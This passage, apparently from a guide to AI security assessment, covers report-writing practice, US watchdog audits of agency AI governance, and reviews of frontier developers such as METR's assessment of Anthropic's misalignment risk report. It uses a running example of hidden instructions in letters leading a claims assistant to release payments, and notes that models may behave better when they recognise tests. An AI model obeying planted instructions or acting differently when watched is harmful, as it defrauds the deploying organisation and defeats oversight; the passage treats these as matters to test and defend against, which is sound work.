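If the assessor lists the three separate findings and the combined one, the summary will show four findings for one chain of events. If three of them each give a loss of €96,000, a busy director could also add these up to €288,000.

A less obvious form of double counting occurs when an assessor uses each of two findings to raise the other's rating. Suppose the assessor raises the hidden-text finding to High because no alert follows, and then raises the alert finding to High because hidden text works. The report now has two High findings based on the same possible loss. AIVSS has a similar problem. Poor records are one of its ten factors and can add about 0.5 to the claims assistant's score, but OWASP also scores untraceable agents as a separate risk.

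Some report formats repeat findings on purpose. The security company Ethiack explains in its *OWASP WSTG Report* that one finding may appear under several test categories. This helps readers who want everything about one category, but anyone who adds up the category counts will get too high a total.

The simplest solution is to give the combined finding one number and one rating, and to track its three conditions separately beneath it. The insurer can then record that the alert works while the payment check is still late. It closes the finding only when all three are done.

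An assessor who combines too many problems under one cause, such as "weak governance", will produce a finding too broad for anyone to close. A useful test is whether correcting the stated cause would probably have prevented each condition. If the monitoring team had never built a way to scan attachments for any system, the missing alert would need its own finding and its own owner. The assessor could refer to that finding in the payment finding and leave the payment losses out of the alert finding's rating.

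### Untested controls, missing evidence and controls that work

Suppose the assessor planned to test the payment tool's off switch at night, but the insurer withdrew permission. The report should list the switch as untested, with the reason and the name of someone who could test it later. The report shouldn't give the switch a severity rating, because the assessor hasn't seen it fail, and shouldn't count it as a pass.

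Untested controls can distort a summary. If 41 controls worked, 9 failed and the assessor didn't test 10, the insurer could claim that 82% of the tested controls worked or that 68% of the controls in scope are known to work. Both figures are correct, so the report should give all three counts.

Missing evidence is a finding only if the criterion requires that evidence. If the insurer's policy requires a written approval and nobody can produce one, the assessor can report that the record is missing. But if the policy only requires handlers to read each letter, and the system doesn't record whether they did, the assessor can't conclude that they didn't. The assessor should then report that it wasn't possible to determine whether the control worked, and might recommend that the system start keeping a record.

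Several scoring methods instead give the worst score when information is missing. Huang and colleagues give a control 0 if they can't find evidence of it, and NVD gives a vulnerability 10.0 if its publisher provides no details. This prevents false reassurance and gives organisations a reason to disclose more. It can also make a system look worse than it is, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Their Cassava example scored 0 on all 15 controls, but it is a demonstration project, and few people would write an incident plan for one. An assessor who assumes the worst should label the rating as an assumption, because a lack of evidence that backups exist calls for different work than evidence that they failed.

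The report should also include controls that work. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, from a course for government auditors, defines findings as favourable or unfavourable. Synopsys notes that clients may ask for a record of the tests performed even when the testers found nothing wrong. "No vulnerabilities identified" isn't enough, because readers can't tell from it how many tests were run.

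For the claims assistant, the assessor could write: "On 14 October, the payment service rejected all ten requests for €501 that we made with the assistant's own credentials." Ten attempts are enough here because ordinary software enforces the limit. The High finding also relies on this result, because its estimate of €96,000 assumes that no single payment can exceed €500.

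## How published assessments report governance gaps and follow them up

US government watchdogs often publish their security assessments, while insurers rarely do. Most large federal agencies have an Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits and inspects the agency independently of its managers. Several of these offices and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have assessed AI since the start of 2025. They usually publish the agency's reply with their findings, so readers can see what the agency promised to do about each one.

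### One finding about 82 uses of AI

The closest match to the insurer's combined finding is in USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, an inspection of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) dated 12 May 2026. The inspectors looked at all 82 AI use cases (individual purposes for which an agency uses AI) that the department had listed as operational. The inspection's single finding covers four problems.

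| Subject | What the inspectors found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation to operate (ATO) | 73 of the 82 use cases had no ATO before they began operating, and 2 of the other 9 lacked required documents | Records for every listed use case |
| Federal requirements | USDA had not met 3 of 7 | Policies and interviews |
| Impact reviews | The chief information officer's office had not performed or documented them as required | A judgmental sample of 8 use cases |
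| AI inventory | Nobody could verify that it was complete and accurate | It relied entirely on yearly self-reporting |

The inspectors picked the eight use cases because their descriptions suggested serious effects on people, so the result can't be generalised to the other 74. The authorisation figures cover the whole list, so they have no sampling error. But if the list is incomplete, more than 73 uses of AI could lack an ATO.

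The seven requirements come from a 2025 memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies are managed. USDA had appointed a chief AI officer, written a compliance plan, released an AI strategy and published an inventory. It had not updated its policies to cover AI or written a policy on generative AI. It also lacked the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's safety or access to public services. USDA got a "Yes" for publishing its inventory even though the inspectors couldn't verify it, so readers need the accompanying text to interpret a compliance table like this one.

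The inspectors say all four problems arose because USDA put introducing AI ahead of cybersecurity and governance controls. Departmental rules had required an ATO for every IT system since 2014, but USDA evidently had no working process for sending new AI to the officials who grant one, which a technical team could not have fixed by patching 73 systems.

The inspectors don't explain why USDA set those priorities, but limited money may be part of the reason. USDA warned in its AI compliance plan that limited funding and staff increased the risk of improper deployments. In October 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported a similar complaint from a USDA IT official about human review of AI. If a staff shortage is the underlying cause, new procedures will add to the workload of the same few people.

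Some of the evidence was also old by the time the report came out. The inspectors used the 2024 inventory because USDA did not publish the 2025 one until January 2026. Their fieldwork ended in March, before the 3 April deadline for the high-impact AI safeguards, yet they marked USDA as non-compliant with them. They may have confirmed this when they discussed the results with officials on 23 April, but the report doesn't say so.

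### What a missing authorisation proves

The inspectors worked remotely. They interviewed officials, examined the inventory, read laws and policies, and reviewed whether security controls complied with departmental rules. They describe no technical tests of the systems, such as vulnerability scans or simulated attacks, so their evidence can't show that any of the 73 use cases has an exploitable flaw.

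A team may secure its system without ever applying for an authorisation to operate (ATO), or may hold an ATO based on paperwork that no longer describes the system. A missing ATO still means that no authorised official formally accepted the risk, and it removes one of the main reasons to believe that anyone checked the controls. GAO has said of a cloud system at another department that issuing the missing authorisation would help to identify the system's risk.

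USDA OIG is not quite consistent in how it describes the risk. Its summary warns that USDA's AI "could be vulnerable", which fits the evidence. It later states that AI systems without an authorization to operate (ATO) create vulnerabilities, because managers have no assurance that controls are in place. A lack of assurance is a good reason to test a system, but it isn't a vulnerability in the technical sense.

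Some of the 73 use cases may also run inside larger systems that do have an ATO. The larger system's controls would give them some protection, although the official who authorised that system may never have considered the AI. USDA planned to spend fiscal year 2026 identifying authorised systems that contain AI, which suggests that it didn't know how many there were.

The count of 73 treats all use cases equally, so a spelling aid would count as much as a tool that helps decide who receives a loan. To learn how much danger the missing ATOs had caused, an assessor could rank the use cases by the data they handle and the decisions they affect, then test a few of the riskiest. USDA had not done the impact reviews that would have made this ranking easy.

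### Four recommendations and the proof required

The chief information officer's office agreed with all four recommendations. The inspectors accepted its plans and stated what evidence would complete each one.

| Recommendation | USDA's plan | Target date in 2026 | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure that impact assessments happen | Require an OMB template for all AI use cases | 30 September | The template and a published regulation |
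| Update policies to cover AI | Review IT policies and revise them where needed | 31 December | Proof of the review and support for the decisions on updates |
| Review and update the inventory continually | Add an AI checklist to all IT purchases | 30 June | The checklist |
| Assess risk, decide on an ATO and analyse impact before AI enters the network | Create a process for reviewing ATOs when AI is introduced | 31 December | The process and the associated impact analysis |

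Naming the evidence in advance is good practice because it prevents later disputes about whether a recommendation has been completed. But most of this evidence is documents. None of the four recommendations sets a deadline for the 73 existing use cases to get an ATO, so USDA could complete all four while many of those use cases still lacked one.

The checklist also covers less than the recommendation it was meant to address. It should catch AI that USDA buys, but it could easily miss a free tool, an agent that an employee builds or a feature that a supplier adds to software the department already owns. The inspectors had warned about shadow AI, much of which never goes through the purchasing process.

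Summaries of a reply can omit important conditions. USDA promised a risk assessment "where needed, and in the absence of any other risk assessment", such as one under FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services. The inspectors' summary keeps "where needed" but omits the rest. Anyone checking USDA's work against the summary could therefore expect assessments that the department never promised. The inspectors also printed the full reply, so readers who consult it can see the missing condition.

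### An early warning at Veterans Affairs

In October 2025, inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began reviewing its use of AI chat tools. Clinicians were using the general-purpose tools VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat to draft medical notes and summarise patients' care. By December, the inspectors had learned from interviews that VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of using these tools.

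VA OIG published *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 15 January 2026, ahead of its full report. The short memorandum describes a governance gap but makes no recommendations. The review followed the usual inspection standards except the one on reporting. VA received a draft ten days before publication.

The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June. By then VA had given its National Center for Patient Safety a seat on an AI committee and was planning to add an AI category to its system for reporting medical errors. The center had asked for such a category in 2025 but had not received a decision. The inspectors credit the memorandum with prompting these first steps, and the timing supports this.

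The report also shows how to investigate harm that nobody records. The inspectors searched the error-reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI, but they did not conclude that the tools were safe. Staff had no category for AI, and VA could not identify which medical records AI had helped to write, so an error could be in the system under another heading.

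The inspectors cite a published study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. A hallucination is a false statement that the AI presents as fact, and 44% of those found could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The study supports concern about this kind of tool, but the inspectors did not measure how often VA's own tools make mistakes, so the rate at VA could be higher or lower.

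The assessment's best evidence of inconsistent governance comes from comparing two kinds of AI tool at VA. The department treated Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact AI and applied safeguards such as testing before deployment. It did not apply the high-impact safeguards to its chat tools, because its leaders thought of them as similar to search engines. Yet of 135 prompts staff had shared in one application, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. An assessor at the insurer could make the same comparison by asking why two tools that do similar work have different controls.

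VA's leaders based their approach on OMB's memorandum, which told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One leader understood this as an instruction to push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level. The inspectors reply that the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. This finding is more persuasive than the USDA finding because it quotes the leaders' reasoning, which shows the reader the decision that produced the gap.

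The three recommendations are that VA define permitted clinical uses, consider extending the Scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and add AI to its patient safety programmes. VA concurred with the last two and, "in principle", with the first. It set a target date of April 2027 for all three, about 15 months after the warning. Its published plans include guidance, training and monitoring but no interim limits on clinical use.

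The inspectors disclosed that they had themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, and had checked its output against the originals. Assessors who use AI this way should make the same disclosure, particularly when they are assessing the same tool.

### Different methods at Homeland Security and the tax service

The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) audited whether the department had developed and applied policies for AI. The audit was published on 30 January 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. The auditors assessed DHS partly against its own 2020 AI strategy and found that it had never drawn up a plan to carry the strategy out. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the auditors made 20 recommendations and DHS agreed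 with all of them. These narrow recommendations are easier to assign than USDA's four broad ones, but readers have to work out for themselves which matter most.

The DHS auditors also found no formal process to identify, review and validate the data in the AI inventory, according to a passage quoted by Biometric Update. Auditors can also check individual entries. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), auditors examined the two cybersecurity entries in DHS's inventory and found that one wasn't AI.

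GAO did this on a larger scale at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Its audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), took almost two years and covered an inventory of 126 active use cases. The auditors looked for empty fields, duplicates and dates in an impossible order, and compared some entries with technical documents. They found at least one problem in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit.

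GAO also found AI tools missing from the IRS's AI inventory, including some that help criminal investigators gather information online. Officials responsible for missing entries knew about the IRS's AI rules but hadn't realised that these covered tools from contractors. USDA's inspectors could report only that an inventory based on self-reporting might be incomplete. Because GAO knew which tools were missing and why, it could make more precise recommendations, such as identifying existing contracts that involve AI and telling the people in charge of them about the rules.

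GAO's method takes longer and can lead to arguments about definitions. The IRS built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to select returns for actual audits. GAO thought these uses needed separate entries because each could carry different risks. The IRS replied that they shared a goal and belonged in one entry. GAO published both views. Its own seems stronger, because a mistake in a research sample matters less than one that triggers an actual audit.

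### Ways to arrange the report

USDA OIG (2025) used a different format for the department's yearly information security audit, arranging the results under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so governance has its own section. For fiscal year 2026, it rated the whole programme at maturity level 3, which is ineffective under OMB's criteria, and made ten new recommendations for five deficiencies.

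Another common arrangement is a list of technical findings followed by a section on root causes. Each format suits a different reader.

| Arrangement | Reader it serves best | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| One combined finding | A senior manager who can change the process behind several problems | Details of individual systems, and which to fix first |
| Separate technical and governance parts | Specialists, and anyone comparing one year with the next | The connection between a flaw and the decision that allowed it |
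| Technical list with a section on root causes | Developers who need to start repairs | Responsibility for the root causes, which often have no owner or deadline |

Suppose the insurer's assessor lists 24 technical findings and explains in a closing section that nine of them arose because nobody reviews new tools. The developers fix all 24 in three months, and the tracking system shows 100% complete. It has no entry for the missing review, so the next new tool may well have the same flaws. The simplest remedy is to record the missing review as a separate finding with its own number, owner and deadline. This finding would cite the nine others as evidence, but its rating would not count their losses again.

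Separate parts are useful when some readers shouldn't see everything. USDA's inspectors published their AI inspection in full because it contained nothing that would help an attacker, but the public version of the 2025 information security audit has redactions. The insurer could give its board and regulator the governance part and share the working attacks only with the people who fix the flaws they exploit.

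For the claims assistant, a technical list with numbered root causes would probably work best, preceded by one page for the board. That page needs only the payment finding, its possible cost and the decisions the board must make. A combined finding like USDA's makes more sense when the assessor has examined a whole organisation and has little technical evidence about any one system.

### The management response

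Before issuing a report, the assessor normally sends a draft to managers, who can correct mistakes in it and may start fixing the problems it describes. While the IRS had GAO's draft, it published a new AI policy that dealt with part of one recommendation. GAO read the policy, narrowed the recommendation to the part that remained and told readers what it had changed. If an assessor drops a finding or recommendation after reading managers' response to a draft and doesn't explain why, readers can't tell whether managers fixed the problem or just persuaded the assessor to leave it out.

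A response should state whether managers agree, what they will do, who will do it and by when. A response of "agree in principle" needs a follow-up question. VA agreed in principle with the first recommendation and promised guidance, but did not say which part it had reservations about. At the insurer, the assessor could ask the head of claims which part they don't accept and record that part as a disagreement or a risk acceptance.

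USDA and the Small Business Administration's watchdog both distinguish between agreeing to act on a recommendation and completing the work. At USDA, "management decision" means that the inspectors have accepted the plan, while "final action" means that the department has carried it out, which its rules require within a year. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) explains that the SBA's watchdog counted its six AI recommendations of September 2026 as "resolved" once the agency agreed to them, but will close them only when it receives evidence. A director who sees "6 of 6 resolved" might reasonably mistake this for finished work.

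### Proof of closure and retesting

To confirm each repair, the assessor can ask for a document, records of its use or a new test. A document is enough when the finding was that a document didn't exist. When the finding was that something didn't work, the assessor needs records or a new test. For USDA's inventory, the assessor could take 20 recent purchases and see whether those involving AI appear in it, which would be a stronger check than getting a copy of the checklist. A stronger check for the ATOs would be to draw a random sample from the 73 use cases and look for a dated decision on each.

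VA OIG intends to check that VA's actions "have been effective and sustained". Checking that they were sustained matters because people tend to follow a new procedure while an assessor is watching and may stop afterwards.

Retesting the insurer's payment finding takes more attempts than the 6% success rate suggests. After a developer adds a filter, the assessor sends 50 more hostile letters and none produces a payment. At a 6% success rate, a useless filter would give that result less than 5% of the time. But the true rate could be as low as about 2%, and then it would happen more than a third of the time:

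0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

To bring that below 5%, the assessor would need 149 clean attempts. Testing the other repair, which makes the payment service check for an approval the assistant cannot create, is quicker. The assessor requests a few unapproved payments with the assistant's own credentials, and the service should reject every one.

The assessor can't retest the third repair, a risk review for each new tool, until the insurer adds a tool. If it adds about two a year, the first record of a review may take six months. Until then, the tracking system could show the repair as "in place, not yet used", since "closed" would claim too much and "overdue" would be unfair to the team that wrote the procedure.

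Someone other than the owner should decide when to close a finding. At USDA, the chief information officer's office sends its evidence to the chief financial officer's office. The insurer's internal auditors could do the same job and would have the skills to repeat a test.

### Overdue recommendations

USDA's first two target dates have passed, but it isn't clear whether the department met them. USDA OIG's web page about the inspection lists the four recommendations but not their status. USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) covers only the period to 31 March, before the inspectors issued the recommendations. The inventory files on USDA's public page are dated January 2026, which is consistent with yearly publication and doesn't show whether staff now keep an internal list up to date.

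The department's chief information officer changed jobs in September 2026, between the two dates (Will, 2026, *USDA CIO Sam Berry departs role to focus on farmer record modernization*). The recommendations apply to the office and remain in force. But a new head may not know what the previous team promised, so a handover should include every open finding.

Agencies can take years to act on recommendations. Between July 2023 and May 2024, GAO made 16 recommendations in three reports that dealt with uses of AI at the IRS. By December 2025, the IRS had implemented two of them. GAO planned to update the status of its eight March 2026 recommendations when the IRS sent its 180-day letter, expected in the fall.

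Watchdogs usually can't force an agency to act, so they rely on publicity and on more senior people. GAO designates some open recommendations as priorities for the head of the agency. Inspectors general list unimplemented recommendations in their reports to Congress, and some post them on a public website. DOJ OIG's entries there for a Justice Department audit that covers AI each give the date of the last status update. This practice is worth copying because, without the date, readers can't tell whether someone checked an "open" recommendation yesterday or two years ago.

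Follow-up also depends on the oversight body having enough staff. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*, the inspectors general of 11 Cabinet departments published fewer audits in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than their average for 2020 to 2024.

The insurer's board should see the age and possible cost of each overdue finding, because the percentage of closed findings is a poor measure of progress. A team could close 18 of 20 findings and report 90% while the payment flaw remains open. The assessor estimates that this flaw could cost up to €8,000 a month. If the insurer already sends every claim with an attached letter to a handler, a late repair mostly takes up handlers' time.

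An owner who needs more time should have to ask someone with the authority to accept the risk. After a second extension, it makes sense to send the decision one level higher.

### Changes that call for a new assessment

Even a properly closed finding can become out of date. When VA's inspectors reviewed the two chat tools, neither could search the web. VA later reported that it had switched on web search in Copilot Chat. The answers may now be more current, but the tool also reads pages written by strangers, which could contain hidden instructions, a risk that an assessment of the old version could not have covered.

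The IRS's AI inventory grew from 126 active use cases in June 2025 to 225 use cases in December. The agency suspended central reviews of AI in March 2025 and restored some of them for high-impact uses in February 2026. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration later examined five high-impact uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Two had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than OMB's 2025 memorandum, so those assessments might not meet the current requirements.

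The insurer can agree on a list of such changes when it closes the assessment.

| Change | Example from government | What the insurer would reassess |
|---|---|---|
| A new source of information | Copilot Chat gained web search | Prompt injection tests and the log of retrieved text |
| A new purpose | An IRS research model began selecting real audits | The impact assessment and the limits on the assistant's decisions |
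| Fewer people to run a control | The IRS suspended quality checks on its inventory after staff cuts | Whether the remaining staff can still operate the control |
| New rules | OMB replaced its memorandum on AI | The criteria, and every finding that depended on the old ones |
| Rapid growth | The IRS inventory grew by almost 80% in six months | The inventory and the size of the samples |

Most of these changes don't require a full assessment. If the claims assistant gains web search, an assessor could repeat the injection tests with hostile web pages in a few days, without retesting the payment limit. If half the claims handlers left, the assessor would need a different check, because the assistant would be unchanged but the people who approve its larger payments would each have twice as much to read.

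Somebody also has to notice the change. A software team will probably know about a new tool, but the personnel department may be the only one that knows three handlers are leaving. The insurer could give one person the list and have them ask each department about it every quarter.

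## Assessing the developers of frontier models

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are harder to assess than the insurer's claims assistant. The assistant could cost the insurer up to €96,000 a year, and the insurer's own policies set out what it should have done. The possible harms from frontier models include biological weapons made with AI's help and systems that escape human control. Few criteria for assessing developers are settled, and the companies keep much of the evidence confidential because competitors or criminals could use it.

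Sampling also helps less when a single failure could be a catastrophe. After 299 clean records, the insurer could say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of its conversations fail. To show in the same way that a model does something disastrous in no more than one task in a million, an assessor would need about 3 million clean records:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000

Even many tests wouldn't be enough if the model behaved better whenever it recognised one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its Claude models lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. So assessors of frontier developers also examine the companies' promises and their arguments that their models are safe enough.

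### What the published frameworks promise

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can see exactly what to dispute.

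Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if, for every criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
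| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying existing practices, perhaps because they can borrow these from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar position in detail, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

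These scores measure published commitments, not practice. A company gets no credit for an internal audit team that its framework doesn't mention, but can still score well by promising audits it never carries out. The first insurer's rule on approving large payments, for example, would have scored well in August, even though a script was releasing the payments at the time. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

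The benchmark is also debatable, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to learn from accidents. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they reply that some harms from AI could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn. The comparison between companies is probably more persuasive than the one with nuclear power, because each commitment behind the 54% has already been made by at least one AI company.

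The wording of the frameworks matters more now that laws refer to them. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to pause training within 24 hours of a failed safety test, but can hardly check a promise that the company "may consider" pausing. Auditors could therefore find fewer violations at a company with vague commitments than at one with strict commitments.

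Companies also rewrite their frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's framework drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. An auditor should record when each version applied and ask who approved removing each commitment.

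### Reviewing a company's argument

Anthropic goes further than a framework in its risk reports, where it argues that the risk from particular models is low. The August 2026 report has a section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The section rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concern how far safeguards would limit the harm. Numbering the claims helps a reviewer accept some and reject others.

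METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The review addresses separately several questions that a single rating would combine.

| Part of the review | What METR reported |
|---|---|
| Claim | As of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low |
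| Best guess | The claim is correct |
| Main reason | The models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training counted for less. |
| Confidence | METR was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk |
| Evidence withheld from the public | It gave METR a less favourable view of one safeguard than the public evidence would have |
| Basis | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and nothing else |
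| Anthropic's control | Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions. |

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These two judgments are compatible. For example, an insurer might be right that hidden instructions will cost it little this year, simply because no fraudster has thought of them. An assessor could accept that estimate without accepting that the insurer's filter would stop such instructions, and the estimate would be out of date as soon as a fraudster tried them.

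METR's agreement with Anthropic has a similar limit. It depends mainly on what the models can't do, so each more capable model calls for a new assessment. METR had previously assessed a conclusion separately from its support. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

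The note on withheld evidence is worth copying. Readers of the public version can't see the examples, but they know the examples count against the company and can adjust their opinion. If METR had written only that it had seen additional evidence, many readers would have assumed the evidence was reassuring.

Anthropic's unused veto is harder to interpret. METR's statement establishes that Anthropic did not block this review, but readers can't tell how many other reviews, if any, were vetoed and never published. A public list of every review a company agrees to, made before the work starts, would let readers see which ones never appeared.

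On 5 November METR reviewed another section of the August report, on the risks of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement matters even if harm was unlikely, because a warning threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

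In a companion report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Four researchers spent 11 weeks on the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know where evidence is missing, but they cannot verify the estimate themselves.

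### The terms for outside assessors

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

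Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms below come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's announcement as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

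| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected alignment tests |
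| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, but Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories, and METR can publicly question it | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
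| Disclosing the effect of limits | METR will describe the scope, access and other limitations | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's terms are the strongest on paper, but they don't apply to every evaluator. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Even METR's review of 5 November came out under a broader rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR had begun that work before the new terms.

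Access to staff may matter as much as access to models. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test because a launch was late. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a gap in the test records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

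OpenAI also selects the staff whom Apollo may speak to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with a complaint might well keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, adds that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

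The ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps some of the most useful evidence from the public. Outsiders can already test released models, so much of the value of working inside a company comes from seeing the unreleased ones. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the company's managers about them.

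OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but a company could use them to exclude a harsh critic. Publishing the number of people it rejected, with a general reason for each, would make that harder.

The companies also want time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix findings among OpenAI's principles for assessors. A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a governance gap, such as an unsigned risk acceptance, because criminals gain nothing from learning about it.

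Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help debug them and improve their alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience for this work. The work may do more for safety than another report would, but if Goodfire later assessed the same models, it would be judging work it had contributed to. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certification bodies forbid a similar mix of advising and auditing.

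Money is a less serious problem than it might appear. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but would prefer pooled or government funding, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

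All these assessors depend on the companies for access, whether or not the companies pay them. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation and could lose future access if it writes a harsh report.

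### Audit duties from the White House and Illinois

Government commitments may make outside assessment less dependent on invitations. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The six have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

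The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An early start gives auditors time to learn how a company works, but the first contracts could leave out some of the controls the standards will require. A company could avoid this by agreeing now to extend the contract's scope once the standards appear.

The two companies also describe the commitment differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to "independent external auditors or evaluators", while OpenAI refers to independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor of controls would have to ask who approved a model's release, whereas an evaluator might only test whether the model deceives people.

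Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Annual audits will be slow compared with the technology. METR's October review covered Anthropic's models as they were in July, and a yearly audit could describe models that a developer replaced months earlier. It would still be a good way to check whether the developer followed its procedures throughout the year, which a test of the latest model can't establish.

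### What an auditor would have to check

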